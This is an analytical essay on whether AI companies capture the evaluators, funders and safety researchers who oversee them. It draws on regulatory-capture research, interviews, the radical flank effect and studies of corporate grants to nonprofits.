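In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the American law professor James Kwak (2014) tried to explain why federal bank regulators had so often sided with banks in the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–09. Self-interest didn't seem to be the whole answer. Many regulators apparently believed that freer markets would make credit cheaper, and respected economists agreed with them. Kwak argued that an industry can also influence its regulators through "shared but not explicitly stated understandings about the world". He called this cultural capture and described how it works through identity, status and relationships.

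Identity matters because people trust members of their own group, even when the group is arbitrary. In one experiment that Kwak cites, participants allocated more money to members of their own group than to outsiders. He also describes how, in 2010, the team setting up a new federal consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution. An executive there introduced himself to a bank regulator's employee, whom he mistook for a member of the team, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

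Status influences people because they defer to those who have it. In another experiment, people who appeared to have done well in a trivia quiz received higher offers in a bargaining game, although the researchers had in effect chosen them at random. Financiers had wealth, glamour and the support of several Nobel prizewinners, so a regulator who could not follow the mathematics of a new risk model had an extra reason to accept it.

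People find it harder to do something that hurts a person they know. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman went to a meeting at the US Treasury in 2009 and came away with more sympathy for the officials he met. "I have been corrupted, a little," he wrote. Kwak, who went to a similar meeting a few months later, noted that cookies were the only material benefit.

Kwak expected these influences to matter most when an issue is complex and regulators have little time to study it. Testing an unreleased AI model fits this description fairly well. But the influences don't always favour industry. Kwak contrasted bank regulators with staff at the Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom join because they want to protect the environment. Evaluators' staff often join because they think AI is dangerous, which might protect them from industry influence in the same way. But some people at AI companies also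 think AI is dangerous, so an evaluator may see them as members of the same group. A campaigner against oil drilling is less likely to see an oil company's staff that way.

The main weakness of this view is that it is hard to prove. Kwak (2013) wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* that the hard part had been telling cultural capture from ideology. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) "completely" conceded that critics who asked how he could prove it had a point. Regulatory decisions have many causes, and nobody keeps records of social ties such as whose children go to school together. The experiments are better evidence that the influences exist than that they are strong. Most involve small sums or trivial tasks, so they can't show how far a professional tester would skew a finding that might matter to millions of people.

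### Seventeen interviews about AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), looked for these channels in AI. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, mainly with people in the United States, including congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers. They did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed people a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked them to add any missing ones and say which were most relevant to AI.

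| Channel | Interviews that raised it | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies promote their own safety policies as a starting point for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately and at dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | University researchers rely on companies for money and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their training data |
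| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be close to admired chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored content |

Only four interviewees called donations and gifts an important channel of influence at the time. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Far fewer discussed the older fear that large companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors.

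Academic capture is the channel closest to the position of an AI watchdog, since researchers who might criticise a company also need its resources. One interviewee said that companies support people whose sincere beliefs already suit them, "rather than paying them to change their view". Another recalled asking a small circle of people at a conference on fairness in computing, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind. A large share had. The story shows how common such ties are, but it also counts against the idea that they silence people, since everyone in the circle was still a critic.

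Interviewees also raised doubts about outside auditors. One said that auditors speak at the same events as people from the industry and thought "a bit of indirect influence" was probably happening. However, no interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak believed bank regulators had identified with banks, and most did not think companies had captured American AI policy.

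The counts show how many interviews raised a channel, not how much that channel changes policy. The table of mechanisms may also have prompted some answers, and the sample was not random and was unlikely to include the industry's defenders. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that capture has already happened. Their study is best used to identify channels to investigate.

### The case against evaluators

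An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), has used these worries to argue against evaluation as a whole. The adviser thinks that the work of METR, the London-based nonprofit Apollo Research, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does harm and should receive no further investment, and that supporters should consider groups such as ControlAI instead. The adviser therefore has an organisational interest in the outcome, as do the evaluators.

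The argument begins with a lack of regulation. Apollo's published account of how its work is supposed to reduce risk assumes that regulations will require independent audits, and action when the results are worrying. The adviser replies that no such regulations exist and that, to the adviser's knowledge, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block or postpone a model. Meanwhile, evaluators have attracted money and talented people that could have gone to campaigning for those laws.

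Readers objected that laws do exist, and named the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and statutes in Texas and South Korea. This is a good answer to the claim that AI is unregulated, but only a partial answer to the claim about audits. The adviser's flat denial is wrong about Europe, where the safety chapter of the code of practice accompanying the AI Act commits the companies that sign it to external evaluation of their riskiest models, with some exceptions. The denial is closer to the truth about California, where SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but doesn't require an outside audit.

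Other readers defended evaluation as preparation for enforcement, arguing that legislators find it easier to require existing tests, with trained people ready to run them, than to create an agency and hope it works out the technical details. This is a strong reply to the charge that evaluation is useless without law, because someone has to develop the tests before a law can rely on them. It is a weaker reply to the charge that evaluators divert effort from campaigning, which depends on what their donors and staff would otherwise have done. Neither side offers evidence about that.

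The adviser also argues that, because leading scientists have warned that AI could cause human extinction, companies should have to show that their research is safe before they continue. Evaluators instead let companies continue until somebody outside finds a danger, and AISI itself says that its tests are not meant to declare any system safe. One sympathetic reader added that even an accurate test can do harm, because a legislator who hears that today's model cannot cause a particular catastrophe may relax, and regret it when a more capable model arrives.

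A critical reader answered that evaluators did not put the burden of proof on the public. In common-law countries people may generally do what no law forbids, so anyone who wants a restriction has to argue for it. The reader gave the example of American medicines, which manufacturers could once sell more or less as they liked. Congress required evidence of safety from 1938 and proof of effectiveness from 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad. On this account, the burden of proof moves after people have documented harm, and evaluators help to document it. The reader explained where the burden lies, but the adviser's complaint is about where it ought to lie. The two positions are compatible unless evaluation makes the burden harder to move, as it would if reassuring results reduced support for a law.

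The most serious charge is that evaluators depend on AI companies, which decide whether and when they get access to a model and what they may disclose. METR's chief executive once told an interviewer that she would not describe its work up to then as "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements left it with no formal authority to alert anyone. The adviser adds that insiders have said they cannot publicly oppose AI companies without losing access to their models. Resource dependence theory predicts this, but the evidence is second-hand testimony from unnamed people. The adviser names no company that made such a threat and no finding that an evaluator withheld. The terms in evaluators' contracts would be better evidence.

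The adviser also cites a web search that found the word "extinction" nowhere on AISI's site, once on Apollo's and twice on METR's. This is weak evidence of silence, because METR's mission statement, which the adviser quotes, includes the phrase "catastrophic risks", and evaluators may have chosen such words to be precise or to reach a wider audience.

Much of the rest of the charge concerns personal and professional ties. METR's chief executive used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, two of Apollo's co-founders left for an AI startup, and a former head of safety at AISI's American counterpart had once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. Several readers disliked this part most. They said expertise is scarce, that financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason, and that critics should judge evaluators on decisions they have made. One pointed out that the house-share was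 nine years old. The adviser answered that evidence need not be conclusive to count, and that outsiders have to rely on such signs because evaluators and companies do much of their business in private.

Both sides have a point. In a small field where nearly everyone knows everyone, an evaluator's friendships at AI companies are very weak evidence that it has softened its findings. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of evaluators who soften their findings have such friends, and so do 80% of those who don't. If you started out thinking there was a 50% chance that a given evaluator had softened its findings, learning that it has such friends should raise your estimate to about 53%. The ties may still matter for the field as a whole, as another reader argued. If all the evaluators belong to one social circle, they may all overlook the same danger, with no outsider there to notice it.

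### When a company's staff fund its critics

In March 2026 a writer in the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most cost-effective ways to do good, described a less direct way for watchdogs to become dependent. The movement had made AI safety a leading cause, and some of its members went to work for AI companies. One of those companies, Anthropic, was worth $380 billion by February 2026, and its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of this money goes to AI safety nonprofits, as the writer expected, people who became rich through Anthropic will fund many of the organisations that watch it.

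The writer called this process Moloch, after an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competitive traps that lead to outcomes nobody wanted. Donors who work together hear the same arguments, know the same people and hold shares in the same company. If they agree often enough, organisations whose work is compatible with Anthropic's plans would receive more money than organisations that want to stop the company, without anyone at Anthropic having to threaten a critic. The donors could not easily use results to correct their mistakes, because the catastrophes they hope to prevent have not happened, so they rely on the judgement of experts, many of whom work at AI companies. One reader added that selection begins earlier, with the kind of person who joins Anthropic.

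The writer defines an organisation as captured once funding weakens its ability to produce findings that threaten the funder, even if nobody ever needs that ability. A nonprofit that took money from Anthropic's staff and kept demanding limits on Anthropic could therefore be captured in this sense without having been co-opted.

Unlike many critics, the writer made predictions. Within five years:

- wealth from Anthropic shares will provide a dominant share of AI safety nonprofits' funding, which the writer put at more than 40%;
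- organisations that have recommended binding limits on advanced AI will grow more slowly than the field as a whole;
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless it finds substantial government or other non-industry money.

The writer would concede being wrong if more than half of the field's funding came from outside the industry and organisations produced findings that led to binding constraints on Anthropic. They also acknowledge opposing forces: governments are spending more on AI safety, foundations with no link to effective altruism have entered the field, and grantmakers may already have good rules on conflicts of interest. They did not know what those rules were and had no figures for current funding.

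The predictions are useful, but some test the view better than others. The first is about dependence, and could come true without any watchdog changing what it says. If Anthropic's staff supplied 45% of the money and sources outside the industry supplied 55%, that prediction would come true, but half of the writer's condition for being wrong would also be met. The prediction about METR has an exception that would be easy to invoke. The one about slower growth tests the mechanism most directly, though slower growth could have other causes. Donors might think that the groups demanding binding limits are badly run, or American charities might avoid such work because the law restricts how much they can lobby.

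### Funding selection in numbers

The prediction about slower growth depends on funding selection, which can change a field's views without changing any group's. Suppose a field has twenty groups, each with one unit of money, and ten of them demand binding limits on AI companies. Donors then add twenty units and give four of them to those ten groups.

| | Before | New money | After | Share before | Share after |
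|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten groups that demand limits | 10 | 4 | 14 | 50% | 35% |
| Ten groups that do not | 10 | 16 | 26 | 50% | 65% |
| Whole field | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100% | 100% |

No group has changed its position or lost money. The groups that demand limits have on average 40% more money than before, so their directors may have no complaint. If one unit pays for five staff, the field has grown from 100 people to 200, and the number working for groups that demand limits has risen from 50 to 70. A journalist who phones someone in the field at random now has about a one in three chance of reaching someone from these groups, down from one in two. If donors add another twenty units and divide them the same way, these groups' share of staff will fall to 30%. With further funding divided this way, it will keep moving towards 20%, the share of new money that these groups receive.

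Researchers have to follow the same groups over time, recording what they say and spend, to separate the effect of donors choosing which groups to fund from the effect of groups changing their minds. Even a clear case of selection would not prove that donors were protecting a company, because they might have been right that the groups they chose did better work.

How much the fall matters depends on what the money is for. If a serious campaign for a binding law costs 12 units, the groups that demand limits can now afford one, which they couldn't before the new donors arrived. But if a parliamentary committee calls twenty witnesses in proportion to what each side spends, ten would have come from those groups before, and only seven would now.

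## The view that working with companies wins what outsiders cannot

In August 2022, a blogger with many readers in AI safety compared the field to an imaginary world where oil companies and environmental groups belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. OpenAI and DeepMind employed two of the largest safety teams, and people worried about the dangers of AI had helped found both companies and Anthropic. Readers kept asking him why people in AI safety didn't fight the companies, since many of them thought AI might end the world.

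He answered that the argument for turning on the companies was "pretty slim". A campaign to shame AI companies, he said, would mostly hurt the ones that respond to shame, and would hand the lead to others. Using made-up dates, he asked whether readers would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. Safety advocates would also lose what the alliance had given them, including well-funded safety teams, access to the newest models and companies' willingness to consider stopgap agreements. AI researchers, whose help they needed, might come to see them the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

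He admitted that the answer might be different if the delay were thirty years instead of four. His argument depends on how much delay a campaign would cause and how much worse the next company would be, and he had no measurement of either. He also treated regulation as something a future coalition might win. By 2026 the European Union, California and New York had all passed laws covering the most capable models, so campaigners could turn to regulation instead of relying on good relations with companies, an option that barely existed when he wrote.

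### The race to the top

Anthropic gave the alliance a more ambitious purpose. If a leading company takes visible precautions, its rivals may have to match them to attract staff and keep the trust of customers and legislators. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "race to the top" in its announcement of the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary commitment that ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two examples in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said the company had held back its first model, Claude, for about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race, and that other companies followed within months when it published the original policy in September 2023.

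The dates roughly fit, since OpenAI published a similar framework that December and Google DeepMind followed the next May. But Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar frameworks don't prove Anthropic caused the others, because shared regulatory pressure could have produced them all. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. The idea also came partly from outside the industry. Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he and the evaluator METR developed it and pitched it to companies. The episode is better evidence that insiders and outsiders can work together than that one company's example led the others to act.

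Anthropic accepts that other hopes failed. It had expected that if a model crossed a danger threshold, this would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed one.

A more basic objection is that Anthropic sped up the race it wanted to improve. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerators* argues that starting a "safety-first" company that competed on capabilities brought dangerous AI closer, and that no later good work could make up for this. To check this, we would need to know what Anthropic's founders and staff would have done if the company had not been founded. If most of them had stayed at OpenAI, the technology might have advanced nearly as fast, even with one fewer company competing.

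### Two people who joined

Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in January 2025. He explained why in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He thinks a leading AI company can reduce risk in ways nobody else can, by making safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, gaining an advantage from being seen as responsible, and telling the world what its models can do.

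He told the interviewer that he is married to Anthropic's president and so has a large financial stake in the company. He said this was part of why he joined, because a nonprofit's main advantage is its neutrality and nobody would have seen him as neutral wherever he worked. This is a good reason for him but for very few others, and he does not think everyone who cares about safety should work at Anthropic.

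Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. In his post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also writes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. One reader called the post a full justification for not taking the job.

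Carlsmith took a job at an AI company because he thinks the company does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He supports efforts to stop everyone from building superintelligence until people understand it far better. But somebody would have to use the extra time to make AI safe, and he thinks companies are well placed to do that work. They can also help restrain AI development by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation.

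His agreement with Anthropic required approval only for public writing about his work there. He could otherwise write freely if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He still expected some pressure from colleagues, and said that losing the freedom to write would be a strong reason to leave.

In the comments on his post, a reader asked why someone who would judge Claude's safety should own shares that might lose value if he judged it unsafe. Carlsmith replied that he would accept the shares for now and keep reviewing the question. He mentioned the money he could give away, but also his family, his security and his freedom to choose later jobs. An Anthropic employee said his shares barely affected his decisions, and another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Neither could prove the other wrong, but an employee who gave up the shares would remove that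 source of doubt.

### What an insider can do

Part of the case for joining companies is what researchers can learn there. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that large models differ in kind from small ones, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Researchers without access to such systems might study the wrong problems.

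That is a strong argument for access but a weaker one for employment, because an outside evaluator with access can study the same model. Inside knowledge also does not always settle how risky a model is. Anthropic says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It then supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous.

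Insiders can also act sooner. Karnofsky describes the work it took to stop users from tricking Claude into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Other staff then had to fit these into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and decide which customers to exempt. An employee can object to a bad exemption on the day somebody proposes it, while a campaigner might hear about it a year later, if at all.

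Karnofsky saw this work first-hand, but he also advised on the policy he credits for it, and he is unsure whether the policy deserved all the effort it received. Employees who attend a meeting also don't necessarily decide its outcome, and one whom managers always hear but overrule is in much the same position as a critic on an advisory council without a vote.

Supporters of this view also hope that companies can develop methods that the law will later require. Karnofsky calls company policies a "testbed" and argues that legislators will find it easier to demand a safeguard from all developers if several already use it. Defenders of evaluations say the same about tests. Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union now expect the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, much as it had started doing voluntarily.

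So governments seem to have learned from company practice. But these rules leave developers to write much of their own frameworks, and Gorz would have asked how many decisions the rules take away from them. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had long defended such policies by arguing that they would turn into regulation, but wrote that people should now have less faith in them.

### "They would go on without us"

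These arguments might still not justify helping a company build something dangerous, so those who join usually add that other people would build it anyway. Karnofsky thinks many people at AI companies don't believe in the danger, and some may accept it for a chance at enormous success. He therefore rejects the common picture of companies caught in a race they all wish they could leave. He expects that if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, progress would slow only slightly. He would welcome the delay, but thinks losing careful people would do more harm than the delay would do good.

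Almost anyone can defend taking almost any job by saying that somebody else would take it otherwise. A chemist at a cigarette company can say so truthfully. To be useful, the argument has to compare the person who joins with whoever would have joined instead.

Suppose a researcher's work would bring a dangerous system ten days closer, and the company's second choice would have brought it nine days closer. By joining, the researcher makes the system arrive one day sooner, which a modest safety improvement might offset. But if the second choice would have brought it only four days closer, the system arrives six days sooner. The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is therefore weakest for the most talented people, whom a company finds hardest to replace and most wants to hire. It is also weaker for people who start a company than for those who join one, because the company may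 not have existed without them.

Even a correct comparison shows only that joining does little harm. The person still has to do some good there, and ought to say in advance what would make them stop. Karnofsky partly did so in his interview, in a passage quoted by a commenter on Carlsmith's post. He said that if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would not want to be part of it. If he were unsure what it wanted, his decision would depend on whether a pause would lead others to act or just to laugh. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race alone, but he doesn't specify the conditions in his post.

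Anthropic relied partly on this reasoning to justify a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. Anthropic may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but some rival will nearly always be pressing ahead, so a promise with this exception will seldom restrain anyone.

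### The Environmental Defense Fund and McDonald's

The partnership between McDonald's and the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an American environmental group known for its scientists and lawyers, shows how outsiders can protect themselves when they work with a company. In the late 1980s, McDonald's sold its burgers in polystyrene foam boxes. The Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Wastes, a network of local campaigners, organised protests against the boxes under the name "McToxics", and children posted used ones back to the company. In August 1990, McDonald's agreed to set up a joint task force on waste with EDF.

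EDF took no money from McDonald's and paid its own staff's expenses. The company could not use EDF's name in its marketing without permission. Either side could leave the project, and each could publish its own conclusions if they disagreed. Under these terms, McDonald's could not buy a softer report, and EDF could leave without losing income.

McDonald's had been preparing to expand a recycling scheme for its foam boxes, but that November it announced that it would replace them with thin paper wraps. The following April the task force published a plan with 42 measures, on matters such as the recycled content of bags and suppliers' packaging. By the partners' own count, the company saved about 300 million pounds of packaging over the next decade.

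Grassroots campaigners complained that they had forced the change and EDF had taken the credit. Others doubted that paper was better than foam. The new wraps were hard to recycle, and in 1991 the chemist Martin Hocking argued in *Science* that making a paper cup used more energy and materials than making a foam one. People who hold the stabilising view could add that McDonald's kept selling as many disposable wrappers and as much beef as it could.

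The campaigners were probably right that their pressure gave McDonald's a reason to want a solution. But the company already had one in mind, and it chose a different one after working with EDF, so the partnership probably also affected what it did. The terms did not remove every conflict of interest, because EDF's reputation would have suffered if the project had produced nothing.

Karnofsky describes a similar campaign for cage-free eggs. When Open Philanthropy became interested in farm animals, many activists were handing out leaflets or hoping for a legal ban on factory farming. Open Philanthropy funded groups that asked food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and the companies often agreed after a few protests. He estimates they have kept about half of these promises, or perhaps more. He says the approach works only where a cheap measure does a fair amount of good. Less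 packaging also saved McDonald's money, whereas an AI company that delays its best model for six months may lose a great deal.

### Insiders, outsiders and the radical flank

The egg campaigns needed some people to design a standard that companies could afford and others to pressure companies that refused it. Many defenders of engagement want a similar division of labour in AI. Protesters and legislators would pressure companies to act, while staff and friendly experts worked out what the companies could do. Karnofsky himself does not think companies can reduce the risk to a low level without government policy.

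Social scientists have studied part of this as the radical flank effect, the helpful or harmful influence of a movement's radical groups on its moderate ones. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term in his work on the American civil rights movement. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine sympathetic to protest, he studied donations to seven major civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Moderate groups such as the National Urban League received more outside money as others became more radical, while the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, which had embraced Black Power, lost outside support.

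Much else changed in those years, including the law, federal spending and the scale of urban riots, so we can't tell from the timing alone what influenced the donors. If the radicals did cause the shift, it was also a case of funding selection.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a campaign group whose demands and tactics the researchers varied between moderate and radical. In the animal rights experiment, for example, the group either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails on delivery trucks. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated that group.

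| What participants rated | First group used moderate tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate group, animal rights | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate group, climate | 69.31 | 73.15 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate group, climate | 48.88 | 53.13 |

The two experiments used different scales, but in both, support for the moderate group rose by about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied), which is a small effect. In the animal rights experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have enlarged the gain, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and could easily contrast them.

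Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. Support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) by the Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate protest.

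A United Nations climate conference took place at the same time and could have caused some of that rise. The better evidence is that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. But they did not become more favourable to climate policies, so the protests may have helped a moderate organisation without helping its cause.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found no gain for a moderate climate group, and lower support for policies such as a carbon tax. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protests made people view the activists less favourably but did no detectable harm to the wider movement. On balance, radical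 protests may help moderate groups slightly, but they seem to reduce the radical group's own popularity more reliably.

These findings are harder to apply to AI. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics made people more supportive of the moderate group, while radical demands alone did not. An organisation that lawfully campaigns for a ban on superintelligence has radical demands and moderate tactics, so it may not increase support for insiders in this way. All these studies measured donations or public opinion, and none tested whether a company's managers concede more to their own safety staff when there are protesters outside.

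### Legitimacy, and when inclusion does not co-opt

A division of labour can break down if insiders turn against the people whose pressure helps them. Simpson and colleagues note that moderate groups may try to dissociate themselves from radical ones to win public support. An AI safety researcher might similarly get managers to listen by calling the protesters ignorant. The researcher benefits at once, while the protesters lose credibility and perhaps donors. If enough researchers did this, the pressure would fade and managers would have less reason to listen to any of the researchers. Insiders can avoid this by criticising particular claims or tactics and saying openly which demands they share.

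Critics also object that a respected person who joins a company lends it legitimacy, whatever they achieve there. Carlsmith accepted that his joining Anthropic would do this to some extent, and tried to reduce the effect by publishing how far he agreed and disagreed with the company. Careful readers of his post would not take his job as an endorsement, but many more people will know where he works than will read the post.

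Holdo, who argues that co-optation may be the wrong strategy for elites, studied a case in which inclusion seems to have left critics independent. Residents of Rosario, Argentina, helped decide how to spend some of the city's budget and kept criticising the authorities. According to Holdo, officials had their own reason to leave the participants free. The programme could earn the government legitimacy only if residents believed in it, and they would have stopped believing in it if officials had visibly controlled the participants.

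An AI company has a similar reason to leave an outside reviewer alone. It has less reason to leave its own employees alone, because outsiders already discount employees' praise of the company. The company mainly needs its employees' work, so it will tolerate a good deal of criticism from researchers whom rivals would readily hire. It has less reason to tolerate criticism from employees it could easily replace.

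## Whether industry money changes what watchdogs say

When a nonprofit agrees with a company that funds it, the money may have influenced its position, or the company may have chosen to fund it because they already agreed. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations in older industries such as banking, energy, textiles and medicine, where records are better than they are for AI so far. The most useful studies compare what the same organisations say with and without the money, which gives an approximate picture of what they would have said if they had not been funded.

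### Company grants and comments on federal rules

An American federal agency must normally publish a draft of a new rule and invite comments on it, usually for 30 to 60 days. It then has to consider the comments, and it publishes a discussion of them with the final rule. Officials expect a company to argue for its own interests, so they may be more impressed when a charity or a research group takes the same position. They could be misled if they don't know that the company has been funding that group.

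In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) examined whether corporate donations change what nonprofits say in comments on federal rules, using comments from 2003 to 2016. They started with 1,397 large American companies from the Fortune 500 and S&P 500 and found charitable foundations belonging to 532 of them. Foundations must report every grant above $5,000 on their tax returns. The researchers used names and locations to match these grants to about 11,000 nonprofits that had commented on at least one federal rule.

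A simple comparison of funded and unfunded groups would have been misleading. A drug company tends to fund medical charities, and both tend to comment on medical rules, whether or not the money has any influence. So the researchers followed each pair of company and nonprofit over time and checked whether the two were more likely to comment on the same rule if the company had given the nonprofit a grant that year or the year before.

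On average, a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule in 0.175% of the years in which they could have done so. A recent grant from the company to the nonprofit raised that figure by 0.133 percentage points, or 76%. The increase fell to 46% after also accounting for years in which either organisation was unusually active. In that comparison, the two were no more likely to comment on the same rule in the year before a grant, so companies do not seem to have been rewarding nonprofits for earlier comments.

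These percentages are tiny because most pairs are unrelated. But large companies fund many nonprofits, and about a tenth of the average company's comments were on rules that one of its recent grantees had also commented on.

Because two organisations can comment on the same rule and disagree about it, Bertrand and colleagues compared the content of their comments. Software turned each comment into a list of numbers summarising its vocabulary, with extra weight for words that few documents contain, and comments with closer lists were scored as more similar. After a recent grant, the nonprofit's and the company's comments were more similar than was usual for that pair, by 6.1% of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would move a pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The estimate does not meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. A looser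 comparison, which did not follow each pair over time, gave a smaller but statistically stronger estimate of 4.7%.

A nonprofit might borrow a company's vocabulary to argue against it. The researchers checked for this by counting negative words in each comment, and found no sign of it. They also found no sign that the nonprofit's and the company's comments became closer in tone after a grant. Counting negative words is a crude way to measure a position, so this doesn't show that positions stayed the same. The study provides good evidence that grants come before comments on the same subjects, but much weaker evidence that grants change which side a nonprofit takes.

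### Paying for a comment or paying for a change of mind

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. One, "comments-for-sale", is that nonprofits change what they tell officials in return for money. The other, "comments facilitation", is a form of funding selection in which the company finds nonprofits that already agree with it about a coming rule, and its money helps them afford to say so.

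In 2010 Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that tries to improve access to housing and credit for poor families and minorities. The next year both commented on a proposed rule that would make mortgage lenders keep 5% of the risk on their loans, with an exemption for the safest ones. Both wanted the exemption to cover more loans. Greenlining objected that the exemption's 20% down payment requirement would prevent many families from buying a home. The donation may have influenced Greenlining's position, or it may have held that position already.

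Greenlining had its own reasons to object and might have written the same comment without the bank's money. Or it might have agreed with the bank but lacked the staff to write a comment without the grant. The grant would have co-opted Greenlining only if the organisation would otherwise have taken a tougher line on the bank. The two comments and the date of the grant are not enough to establish which of these happened, and the researchers do not accuse either organisation of deception.

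They doubt that facilitation can explain everything, because a company would have to direct its money to a nonprofit just when the two happened to agree. The doubt is reasonable, but their own description of large companies weakens it. These companies employ specialists and lobbyists in Washington who follow federal agencies every day, so they often know which rules are coming and which groups are likely to support them.

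Paying charities to say what they already believe can still mislead officials. Suppose ten charities have views on a rule, five on each side, and none can afford to comment. If a company pays the five that agree with it, officials will receive five sincere comments, all on one side. Some evidence suggests that officials respond. When a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment by about 16% of a standard deviation. In these cases, agencies that regularly named commenters also cited the company about a third more often. Allowing for the company's lobbying spending did not change these results. However, a company that cares enough about a rule to enlist its grantees may also take more trouble over its own comments, which could partly explain the results.

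The study was not designed to find grants that bought silence, because a group that never commented left no text to compare. Grants were generally followed by more shared comments, so silence can't be the usual result, but a company may still want it from its fiercest critics. The data also leave out companies' direct gifts and large gifts from their executives, which the researchers could not trace.

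Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that 6.3% of companies' charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is about two and a half times what the companies' political action committees gave to election campaigns each year.

### Groups that changed course and groups that lost their grants

Leaked documents and journalists' reports sometimes reveal what a grant was for. The clearest case collected by Bertrand and colleagues involves the Florida branch of the NAACP, a national civil rights organisation. The electricity company Florida Power and Light gave the branch $225,000. In 2014, while the company was pressing state regulators to restrict rooftop solar power and weaken energy-efficiency goals, it doubled its donations. The branch sent the regulators comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. The regulators cited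 those comments and cut the efficiency goals by 90%. The organisation's director later said it had been clear that the branch had to support the company's position if it wanted the money.

That is unusually good evidence of co-optation, because someone in a position to know described what the branch would have lost by disagreeing. Other cases rest mostly on timing. Save the Children, which had campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks in several American states and cities, received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009 and dropped the campaign in 2010. An association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation it described the evidence as "unclear". Either organisation could have had other reasons. The dentists' change would look more like honest persuasion and less like co-optation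 if new research had appeared at the same time.

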